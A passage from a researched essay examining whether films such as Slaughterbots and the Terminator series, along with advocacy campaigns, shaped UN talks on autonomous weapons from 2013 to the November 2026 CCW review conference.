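None of these officials mentioned the films, though, and there were other causes. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons within days of *Losing Humanity*. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, asked the Human Rights Council for national moratoria, and France, which chaired the CCW that year, proposed the mandate. Science fiction probably increased the coverage, and coverage probably made it easier for a government to take an interest, but how much science fiction contributed to the agreement to meet is unknown.

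Carpenter found that science fiction also helped in a less obvious way, by giving people on opposite sides something to joke about. One example comes from a January 2013 debate about autonomous weapons on Lawfare, an American blog on national security law, between Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch, and three of the blog's writers, who doubted the case for a ban. Malinowski's contribution, which the blog's editor introduced in Wittes (2013), *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, is mostly a careful argument. He wrote that a robot programmed to recognise uniforms might meet children in jackets taken from dead soldiers, and that a ban would be simpler to draft than rules for every such case.

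He thought films shouldn't be the main frame of reference, but shouldn't be dismissed either, since their writers had spent half a century imagining the danger of giving machines too much autonomy. He warned his opponents that films would portray them as villains, or as naïve characters who see their mistake only at the last moment, if the weapons were built. He attached a clip from *Terminator 2*.

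Wittes was delighted with the post, but nobody changed sides, and within six weeks he was attacking Human Rights Watch's rhetoric. The jokes seem to have made the disagreement friendlier, a modest effect but a useful one if people are going to spend years in meetings together. Everyone in this exchange was a Washington commentator or advocate, and a joke about an American film might not work as well between, for example, the Pakistani and Russian delegations.

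### Who mentioned the Terminator at the UN

The May 2014 meeting provides the best evidence on whether campaigners used science fiction to persuade diplomats directly. Carpenter, who attended, reports that no campaigner invoked the Terminator or Robocop in arguments on the floor. The Terminator reference came from Nils Melzer, a legal expert who thought existing law adequate and saw "great military potential" in the weapons. He opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and told delegates not to get carried away by the nightmare. The United States likewise asked states to concentrate on where the technology was heading, "not images from popular culture".

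This supports Carpenter's view that fiction had become a tool for the campaign's critics. By mentioning the Terminator, a speaker could suggest that the other side feared a film without showing that anyone had relied on one.

Carpenter goes further in the 2014 article, saying that the speakers who referred to science fiction were supporters of autonomous weapons trying to dismiss the campaign. Wareham's record contradicts this. Sierra Leone's delegation warned that "Frankenstein's monster could come back to haunt its creators". Brazil used the legend of the Golem, a clay servant that its maker brings to life, to argue that technology isn't always the best answer in war. Its ambassador, who chaired the session on ethics, also called Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics "fundamental". The International Committee of the Red Cross did ask delegates to set science fiction aside, but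 only so that they would examine "science fact", meaning weapons that already had some autonomy.

A few diplomats used stories to express concern, without prompting from the campaign as far as the record shows. They chose older and more literary stories than the newspapers did. Frankenstein and the Golem are about makers who lose control of their creations, which is close to the question of responsibility that delegates were discussing. The Terminator was less relevant because it mostly brings to mind a machine that hates people, which nobody in Geneva was proposing to build.

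### The charge of scaremongering

At the meeting, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype". He still supported a moratorium until states knew what they were regulating, and opposed fielding any weapon that couldn't comply with the laws of war. But he believed that robots might eventually behave better than frightened or angry soldiers, in which case a ban adopted out of fear would lead to more civilian deaths.

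Greg McNeal, a law professor, had made the charge in more detail the year before. The dispute began when Human Rights Watch emailed supporters asking them to petition President Obama. Wittes (2013), *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, reprinted the email on Lawfare. It warned that a killer robot might shoot a child who ran into the street with a toy gun, or fail to understand a mother's plea for her child's life. Malinowski admitted that the language was "clearly over-simplified", but defended it as the kind of activism that "tells policy makers that the public would be horrified", and said that a more thoughtful discussion could follow.

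McNeal didn't accept that the email was an exception. In a Forbes article quoted in Wittes (2013), *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*, he pointed out that the organisation's own experts used the same phrases in a video and in an article by Steve Goose, the head of its arms division, who wrote of the weapons' "march from science fiction to reality". McNeal concluded that fear was central to the strategy, and that Malinowski had more or less said so.

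Carpenter replied that the concern came from robotics and law, and that the press had used Hollywood images for years before the campaign existed. Campaigners' reports to governments were about legal principles, and even their press releases moved quickly from a catchy title to technical matters. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter also cited survey evidence that calling the weapons "killer robots" barely changed Americans' opinions of them.

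I think the two were partly arguing about different things, and each was right about one of them.

The mother and child in the email illustrate a legal concern about whether a machine can identify who is a threat. They don't come from Hollywood, so the charge of borrowing from films mostly fails. The charge of using fear is harder to answer, because the email was plainly meant to frighten people and Malinowski defended it on those grounds. Whether that is wrong depends on whether the danger is real, which the two sides already disputed.

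Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that the campaign presented the weapons as too extreme a security threat, and note that after a decade there was still no ban. But the talks required consensus, so a single country could block a treaty, and the lack of one is poor evidence about the effect of anyone's choice of words.

### "Killer robots" for the press, "meaningful human control" for delegates

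Campaigners told Carpenter that they used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand the term. With governments and military lawyers, they used "fully autonomous weapons" and talked about distinction and proportionality. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, and proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

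The most successful phrase with delegates was "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, coined it, and the campaign made it a central message before the 2014 meeting. Delegates can endorse it more easily than a ban on killer robots, because they do not have to accuse any country of building something monstrous or first agree on what an autonomous weapon is. It also concerns what people must keep doing, which officers and lawyers already have views about.

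Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, written by a disarmament project within the campaign, calls the idea the main common ground at the meeting. Wareham lists Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the states that stressed it. The chair's report was more guarded, saying that many delegations found the idea potentially useful and others wanted further study.

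Part of the appeal of "meaningful human control" was that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant, so a government could agree to the phrase without committing to much. Germany and Switzerland both asked for its meaning. India called human control a "vague concept", and the United States said the phrase didn't cover everything people do when they develop and use a weapon. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, warned that the idea might cast doubt on many weapons already in service. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it would not be satisfied with the phrase as a substitute. The United Kingdom said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons, yet by 2017 it strongly opposed even a politically binding measure.

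The two vocabularies also implied different ideas of what the weapon is. "Killer robot" suggests something that acts on its own. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon adviser, urged delegates not to anthropomorphise machines, and the American delegation insisted that weapons don't make decisions. If the machine is only a tool, the people who programmed and launched it remain legally responsible, and existing law may be enough. Pakistan replied that this was "a killing machine" rather than an ordinary weapon, and that applying the old principles to it was "highly debatable".

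The press message could still matter in the legal debate because of the Martens Clause. Under this old provision of the laws of war, people not covered by a specific rule remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". If public conscience counts in law, public horror at killer robots is relevant to diplomats. Brazil called the clause a "keystone" of humanitarian law. The United States rejected the argument, saying that the law would then have to change whenever public opinion did, and that people often denounce new weapons. Alarming voters would therefore have had little influence on the American delegation's legal position, whatever its effect on American politics.

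### What advocates can't tell us about diplomats

Carpenter mainly interviewed advocates, so the study is strongest on what campaigners feared, what they chose to say and why. It contains much less about how their words affected the people they were trying to persuade. An advocate who says that mentioning the Terminator put delegates at ease is reporting an impression, and may have spoken mostly to delegates who were already sympathetic.

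Carpenter's role in the campaign adds to the difficulty. Wareham lists Carpenter in the campaign's delegation to the 2014 meeting, as a consultant to Article 36. That role gave Carpenter access to strategy discussions that outsiders rarely see, and it was probably the only way to do this kind of study. But it also meant observing diplomats as a member of the delegation, and a sceptical military lawyer might have been less candid as a result.

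The public statements can't replace interviews with the diplomats. They show that Sierra Leone mentioned Frankenstein, but not whether the comparison came from an ambassador, a speechwriter or a newspaper. They also don't show whether delegates who kept quiet found the subject silly, or whether a colleague's joke about robots made it harder to get a minister's time.

Many of the relevant people weren't in Geneva. China's delegation said at the end of the meeting that it had to take the discussion back to its capital, and that many countries were still working out a policy. New Zealand's representative couldn't give a detailed national position and promised only to recommend further work. Carpenter's evidence largely leaves out the officials at home who would receive the delegates' reports.

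## What did the film Slaughterbots show diplomats, and was it accurate?

Stuart Russell worried that if nobody has to steer a weapon, a handful of people can launch as many as they can buy. He was never concerned that autonomous weapons would take over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, but a very senior official at the US Defense Department had told him, apparently in all seriousness, that the department's experts saw no risk of that. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he thought of making a video because researchers were failing to explain the risk of weapons launched in large numbers to the public, the military, the State Department and diplomats.

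### A product launch that goes wrong

The Future of Life Institute paid for the film. Russell wrote a one-page outline, but little of it survived. The production company came up with the central idea of a chief executive presenting a new product on stage. The drones are computer-generated, even the one resting in the executive's hand. The makers considered 10 or 15 names for them. They wanted to avoid "drone" because the word properly means an aircraft that a person pilots remotely, and American officials did not want their drones drawn into treaty talks.

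The executive works for a fictional company called StratoEnergetics. He shows his audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. The drone dodges an attempt to catch it, then blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. He calls nuclear weapons obsolete. For $25 million, he offers enough "unstoppable" drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the product to kill members of Congress from one party, and later student activists. In the last forty seconds, Russell warns that the technology exists and time is short. He says that AI could do enormous good, even in defence, but that machines must not choose whom to kill. He adds that thousands of other researchers agree with him (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017).

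Delegates may not have known they would see a film. The meeting newsletter that carried Wareham (2017), *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, also carried a notice of the side event. The notice advertised the campaign's new publications but didn't mention Russell or *Slaughterbots*. Anyone who chose the event from that notice would have expected a policy briefing, though the film was already online and in the news.

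### Sixty million views, by the makers' count

The best-known figure for the film's reach comes from the institute that funded it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Davey, 2018), an update on the institute's website, reported about 60 million views by 30 April 2018 but did not explain how the institute had counted them or on which sites. Crowder wrote of "hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube" in early December 2017, and *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that the film had passed 2 million views by 22 December. Copies on other platforms could account for much of the difference, but nobody outside the institute seems to have checked.

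Press coverage is easier to verify, because Wareham listed the articles. The campaign found at least 369 in eleven languages, including 161 in English and 58 in Spanish. The list can't serve as a count of articles about *Slaughterbots*, because the articles are about the Geneva meetings and the list starts a week before the film came out, with reports on the Australian and Canadian scientists' letters.

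### "The robots are not taking over the world"

Emanuel Teicher of the ICT4Peace Foundation, who observed the talks, thought the film had little to do with the delegates' discussions. He wrote in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2017) that it set the tone for the public debate, while delegations were still "debating the basics". They could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, or whether any existed. The Netherlands proposed a working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching set criteria without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it starts.

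The film's drones, which had no human control, plainly fit that definition. They made an effective warning but didn't help much with the drafting, because delegates were stuck on less obvious cases. In an interview the next summer, Amandeep Gill, who chaired the meeting, gave the example of an American system in Iraq that fired automatically at incoming rockets and mortar shells, under some degree of human control. States had to decide how much control was enough.

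Gill is the only person with an official role in the talks whose reaction to such images is well documented. On the last day of the session he told reporters, "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) presents this as an attempt to calm hysteria that the film had stirred up. But an Agence France-Presse report from that day, *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017), describes him as answering criticism of the slow pace of the talks and does not mention the film. He may have had the film in mind when he warned against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue", but campaigners had given him other reasons for that warning.

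The Verge's interview with Gill is better evidence. Asked whether the talks were about the Terminator "or tiny autonomous drones exploding on people's heads", he replied that he didn't find images of "Terminators or drones going berserk" very helpful for an advanced conversation. He preferred to talk about the loss of human control, and added that fear was a poor basis for policy. So the chair grouped Russell's drones with the Terminator, the image they were supposed to replace. He had some grounds for this, since killer swarms have a long history in fiction. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper on the catastrophic risks of drones, traces them from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. But Gill was objecting to the tone of the images and did not say that the weapon was impossible.

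Military researchers were more interested in whether the weapon in the film would work. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics, citing the film, tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that the victim would be very unlikely to survive. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study by Kallenborn for a US Air Force research centre, opens with *Slaughterbots*. Both show that the film got the attention of people who advise on defence, but neither was a change in policy.

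### Scharre against Russell

The most detailed criticism came from Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon adviser, by then at CNAS. In the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017, he called the film great propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Russell replied in January with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, so the defence came from the film's own makers. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reprints much of their reply.

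In a second article, introduced by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but differed over how governments, armies and terrorists would behave. He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

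On mass production, Russell and his co-authors pointed to existing military drones. Factories were already making the Switchblade, an American drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan designed to kill people, and it now came with a launcher for several at once. In 2016 the US Air Force released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and the drones coordinated their own flight. The Perdix was unarmed, but Russell and his co-authors doubted that anyone needed 103 of them in close formation just for reconnaissance. They expected that an arms race would make such weapons smaller, cheaper and more numerous.

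These examples show that militaries wanted small drones in quantity. They are weaker evidence that governments would build them as weapons of mass destruction, which was the assumption Scharre attacked. The Switchblade still needed a radio link to its operator, and its buyers meant it for use against soldiers. The reply to Scharre was that anyone could easily turn it on civilians. That is true of most weapons, though few others would let one person attack thousands of civilians at a time.

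Scharre listed American efforts to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare, or otherwise defeat small drones", and said that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast through walls to let the small ones in, but Scharre answered that a building could have several layers of protection. Russell and his co-authors replied that Britain had every reason to find a defence against German bombers during the Blitz, yet after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, less effective than at the start.

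Chicken wire can protect a window or a parliament, but not everybody walking through a city. Russell had told Crowder that friendly drones have a similar limit, because a defender would have to station them almost everywhere in advance to fight hostile ones. Scharre replied, in an interview with Breaking Defense, that people invest more in countermeasures as a threat grows. Russell and Scharre can both be right if the defences arrive late, in which case they disagree about how many people would die in the meantime.

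Scharre was most confident that terrorists would not get weapons like those in the film. Governments do keep many military weapons from them, and he expected this to continue, although he accepted that nobody could stop a terrorist from turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon. Russell and his co-authors thought that mass production would put the film's weapons within terrorists' reach. A factory-made microdrone would probably cost less than an AK-47 and would not need a trained fighter to carry it. They estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of $2 billion could have bought millions of them.

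Their price was plausible. A writer on Lawfare estimated that with a $10 million development budget he could produce slaughterbots for about $200 each. At that price, $2 billion buys ten million, and the fictional executive's $25 million order would buy about 125,000, enough to kill half of a city of 250,000 if each killed one person. But a low production cost doesn't mean that anyone will sell the drones, and their own estimate applied only if the drones were "available on the black market", which Scharre doubted.

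The last dispute was about whether a treaty would help. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building their own weapons, and might not cover the ones in the film, since those weapons are fairly good at hitting only their intended targets. The second objection depends on the treaty's wording, because a ban on weapons that lack human control would cover even very accurate ones.

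Russell and his co-authors answered the first objection by calling it "inconsistent with the historical record". Russell had told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty against them has kept anyone from mass-producing them, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing large orders. He thought the same could work for drones, because an attacker could find pilots for a few dozen and would need autonomy only for much larger numbers, such as tens of thousands. This is a good argument that a treaty could prevent swarms, but it implies that a treaty would do little about an assassin with one or two drones. Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even, and thought a partial ban, covering only weapons aimed at people, was possible.

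Other specialists were just as divided. The writer on Lawfare thought people had limited ability to defend themselves against the threat shown in the film, while Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, worried in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* that the film would cause panic and distress. Within a few weeks, non-state groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) ended by predicting larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomous drones that would eventually cooperate, but none large enough to count as mass destruction.

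### The predictions in 2026

Armed forces now use or have tested most of the components of the weapon shown in *Slaughterbots*, but no known attack has combined them as the film does.

The film was most accurate about the scale of drone production. Small, cheap drones have become ordinary weapons in the war in Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin has said that Russia produced 1.5 million drones, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a survey of the subject. Civilians are among the victims, and UN News (2025) reported that Russian drones had struck people in Kharkiv in hundreds of attacks. Scharre's doubts about mass production look much weaker than they did in 2017, although the factories are supplying a war between two armies rather than stockpiling drones for a massacre.

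The drones used in Ukraine are cruder than the film's. In *Slaughterbots*, three grams of explosive are enough to kill because the drone places them against the victim's forehead. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes the usual bomb in Ukraine as a modified 350-gram grenade dropped by a small quadcopter. One grenade often fails to disable its target, so the operator has to drop several.

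It is harder to establish whether drones have chosen their own victims. The most cited case is Libya in 2020, where fighters used the Kargu, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, in breach of an arms embargo (World Economic Forum, 2022, citing the UN). The Kargu has a 1.1-kilogram warhead and, according to STM, an autonomous attack mode. The UN's panel of experts on Libya wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. In describing this capability, the panel did not establish that a Kargu had picked out and killed a person by itself. A drone with an autonomous mode can also attack under an operator's control, and the wreckage may be identical in both cases.

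In Ukraine, a person usually seems to pick the target before software takes over. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. This makes a drone much harder to jam because it no longer depends on a signal, but it is not fully autonomous under the definition used in this debate, since a human chose the target. Human pilots still directly control some of the war's most remarkable robots, such as the Ukrainian speedboat that shot down two Russian fighter jets.

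In a July article, Choussat (2026) argued that most of the technology for a real slaughterbot was already at the front. Reconnaissance drones have fist-sized bodies, and semi-autonomous weapons such as Russia's V2U can track people. The remaining step is to fit everything onto one small, efficient machine that can navigate a city. Another posting of the article, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, treats this as a modest obstacle for an attacker who doesn't care whom the drones kill.

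That condition matters because the film's killers do choose their victims, politicians by party and students by their activism, which requires drones that can recognise individuals. STM advertised face recognition on the Kargu, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used it to kill. The war in Ukraine has also given armies little reason to perfect it, since soldiers usually attack any enemy troops in a certain place, whoever they are. If Choussat is right, a massacre by drones that can't tell people apart may be easier to carry out than the selective murders in *Slaughterbots*.

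Russia sends large groups of cheap drones at night to overwhelm Ukrainian defences, but these are not swarms in Scharre's sense unless the drones coordinate with one another. Unarmed Perdix drones did so in a 2016 test. Russia's tactic offers some support to both sides of the argument about defences. Russia would not need it if Ukraine couldn't shoot drones down, and it can succeed because no defence stops all of them.

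Terrorists and other non-state groups have used small drones, as the film predicted, but on a small scale. The Islamic State turned them into flying bombs, and somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two. The delivery of Kargu drones to non-state groups in Libya counts against Scharre's view that governments would keep military weapons from such groups. But arming one side in a civil war is a different failure from letting terrorists acquire thousands of drones. Eight years after the exchange, his forecast of larger attacks short of mass destruction has been more accurate than the film's.

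### The sequel and *Immoral Code*

The Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before another CCW meeting in Geneva. It again showed fictional attacks on civilians, but the makers narrowed their demand to focus on weapons that target people. This was close to the partial ban Russell had described in 2017. They also relied less on the authority of AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Special newsletter slaughterbots sequel* (2021) endorsed the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a new treaty and asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition. A Red Cross lawyer joined Russell, Tegmark and Richard Moyes for a panel discussion.

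The sequel got over two million YouTube views in just over a week. It's less clear which officials saw it. The institute invited requests to distribute the film. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* mentions the Geneva meeting and the panel, but not a screening for delegates like the one in 2017.

*Immoral Code*, a documentary that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots released in 2022, differs more from the original, with no imaginary product or terrorist plot. It is about when, if ever, taking a life is acceptable, and whether a computer could tell the difference. Scharre's points about chicken wire and black markets don't affect the moral objection to such weapons, because somebody who thinks a machine should never decide to kill will object to one drone as much as to a million. UN officials have made the same objection. In 2025 Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of the UN's disarmament office, told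 UN News that giving machines full power to take a human life was "morally repugnant" and that international law should ban it. But Nakamitsu was repeating what the Secretary-General had "always said", so the statement isn't evidence that *Immoral Code* persuaded anyone at the UN.

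## Did films and campaigns change what states did about autonomous weapons?

Campaigners deserve much of the credit for getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda, but there is very little evidence that a film changed any government's position. States had already been discussing these weapons at the UN for more than four years when Russell showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in 2017. In November 2026 they still had no binding rules, and the most powerful opponents of new law in 2017 still opposed it.

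### From the first expert session to the failed conference of 2021

The Group of Governmental Experts was at first allowed only to discuss autonomous weapons, not to negotiate rules for them. As its first session ended, the AI professor Toby Walsh was confident that countries would eventually agree on a ban. Common Dreams quoted him as worrying only about whether they would do it now or "wait for people to die first".

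The group agreed on most of its guiding principles in 2018. One was that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed that statement in a message to the group's March 2019 meeting. According to Scoop, he also called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and asked for international law to prohibit them. Many of the 90 states at that meeting also wanted to negotiate a treaty, according to a campaign statement that Human Rights Watch (2019) published.

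In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven non-binding principles. They also asked the group to spend two more years on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", wording that suited both governments that wanted a treaty and those that didn't. That autumn at least 16 foreign ministers had joined France and Germany in a declaration supporting a "normative framework". The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, pointed out there was little agreement on whether the phrase meant informal guidelines or a treaty.

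The pandemic then disrupted the talks, and the next good opportunity to open negotiations was the review conference of December 2021. The Future of Life Institute released its sequel to *Slaughterbots* about two weeks beforehand. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. Because a single state can block a decision under the consensus rule, this outcome is weak evidence of how most delegations saw the film. The film evidently didn't remove the objections, though the objecting delegations may not have watched it.

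### A majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, so its votes give a better idea of how many governments want to act. In its disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 156 for another in 2025. Neither resolution is binding. The 2023 resolution was the Assembly's first on the subject, so there is no earlier vote from before *Slaughterbots* for comparison.

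In 2023, the CCW parties in Geneva gave the expert group a new three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument," without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the meetings went on. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), he opened the last session by telling delegates that their task was to complete this mandate, "Nothing less, but also nothing more."

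States adopted a report on 4 September 2026. They agreed on what makes autonomous weapons distinctive, that the laws of war apply to them, and that people must exercise control and judgement so that the weapons are used in compliance with those laws. They also listed ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The group removed a good deal from its text to get every state to agree. Delegations described the losses a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil regretted that the group had dropped the need for the weapons to be reliable and predictable, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Cuba regretted the loss of the references to ethics. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It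 didn't name them, but Løvold blames the United States and Russia.

At the same meeting, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to move on to negotiations. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought the weapons had "big advantages", including for compliance with the laws of war. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, and India warned against stigmatising new technologies. Singapore objected that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out.

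### The review conference of November 2026

In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to use the review conference to open negotiations on a new protocol to the CCW. When the conference began on 16 November, the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had jointly proposed negotiations (ABC News).

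Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, which delayed everything else. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported from Geneva. Politico reported that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

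Løvold followed the text as it weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday afternoon somebody suggested a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". That wording was also gone by about two in the morning.

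Delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report back in 2028. The agreement includes no mandate for a binding treaty but doesn't rule one out.

The accounts agree that Russia did most of the blocking and that the United States also resisted binding rules. There is less evidence about other opponents. Two unnamed EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted. Turkey had praised the expert group's text in September as "a solid basis" for future work, according to another United Nations transcript, so a delegation's praise for the talks is weak evidence that it wants a treaty. France asked for a partly binding document, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

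Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it less favorably. Max Tegmark, whose institute made *Slaughterbots*, was much less pleased and said states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

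### Looking for the films in the record

If a film had influenced these talks, we would expect some trace. A delegate might mention the film in a statement or repeat an argument specific to it. A government might change its position soon after a screening, or an official might later cite the film as a reason.

At the September preparatory meeting, none of the first 23 delegations to speak mentioned a film, podcast or book. Austria, Panama and Cuba did cite a joint appeal for a treaty by Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. This was only one meeting, and delegates had little reason to bring up a film because they were there to discuss the next mandate. But diplomats have mentioned fiction in formal statements before, bringing up Frankenstein and the Golem in 2014.

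Researchers have searched the written submissions that the United States made to the CCW between 2014 and 2022 for ideas from the *Terminator* films. They found hopeful ideas that also appear in the first two films, about machines that protect people, obey human commands and use force with superhuman accuracy. So the films can be used to argue for autonomous weapons as well as against them. But the resemblance doesn't show that the films influenced the submissions, since a military lawyer could argue that a weapon is more accurate without having seen the films.

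Campaigners at the November conference warned of an "Oppenheimer moment", according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The 2023 film about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, may have made the comparison more familiar, but he was famous long before it. The warning also came from campaigners rather than state officials.

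Changes in states' positions are harder to interpret. The campaign counted 22 states in favour of a ban at the end of the 2017 session and 30 by March 2020, so only eight joined in the more than two years after *Slaughterbots*. The 130 states it counted in 2026 supported a binding instrument, which could restrict some autonomous weapons without banning them all, so some of the increase comes from asking a broader question. Most of the remaining increase came long after the first film, whatever caused it.

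A few important governments made new statements in the months after the screening. From April 2018, China gave signals that observers took as support for a ban on using the weapons, but not on developing them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told Wired magazine that year that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that either had *Slaughterbots* in mind, and France's request for a hybrid document in 2026 shows that a strong public statement may commit a government to very little. Germany's early position can't have come from the film, because the country's governing parties had called for a ban in their 2013 coalition agreement.

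Opponents of regulation changed their positions least. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even a politically binding measure in 2017, and all four reportedly resisted binding rules in 2026.

The best-documented reaction to a film by an official is still that of Amandeep Gill, who chaired the 2017 session and found images of drones "going berserk" unhelpful. In the reports from November 2026, the people who explain why they want a treaty talk about law, ethics and the speed of the technology. None of them credits a film, not even the staff of the Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*. One of the staff, Anna Hehir, warned NPR that criminals and other non-state groups could buy autonomous weapons or make their own. The film had given much the same warning nine years earlier, but by 2026 the institute could make the argument without it.

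A film could also have influenced states indirectly, by impressing somebody at the Red Cross or in a foreign ministry who later persuaded others, and the public record can't rule this out.

### What else was pushing governments

The best-supported alternative explanation is the influence of Guterres and the Red Cross, because delegates named them. Both also gave governments a specific goal to support. Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations, and the Red Cross asked before the conference for binding rules within a year. Guterres had put autonomous weapons on his disarmament agenda in May 2018, six months after *Slaughterbots* came out, but the campaign had been lobbying the UN for five years by then.

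The experts' letters are harder to separate from the films. Sauer wrote in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that autonomous weapons had drawn widespread media attention, particularly since a 2015 open letter signed by more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. By March 2019, the campaign counted over 4,500 experts who had signed such letters, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had just won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The Future of Life Institute had organised the 2015 letter, and Russell mentioned thousands of fellow researchers at the end of *Slaughterbots*. A diplomat impressed by the film may have been responding to the scientists behind it, who had issued their warning two years earlier.

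The wars of the 2020s made autonomous weapons seem like a present problem, which letters and films could not do. In a statement to UN consultations in New York, Stop Killer Robots (2025) said that people saw these weapons as "a future problem" when its campaign began, and that reports from Gaza and Ukraine had changed this. In Sudan, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures that NPR cites. Most of this evidence concerns drones in general, which people still control. Burkhalter (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used a weapon that targets people without human intervention.

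War also gives governments a reason to keep autonomous weapons. An army that sees drones decide battles will want better ones. A month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A film about a massacre might persuade a government without these weapons that they are dangerous, but a government that is building them probably knows that already and worries more about lacking them when an enemy has them.

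Military interest and the consensus rule explain the November 2026 result quite well. A clear majority of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, and they would probably have got a mandate to do so under majority voting. The films may have helped build that majority, but under the consensus rule it could not overrule Russia.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and a weapon without victims

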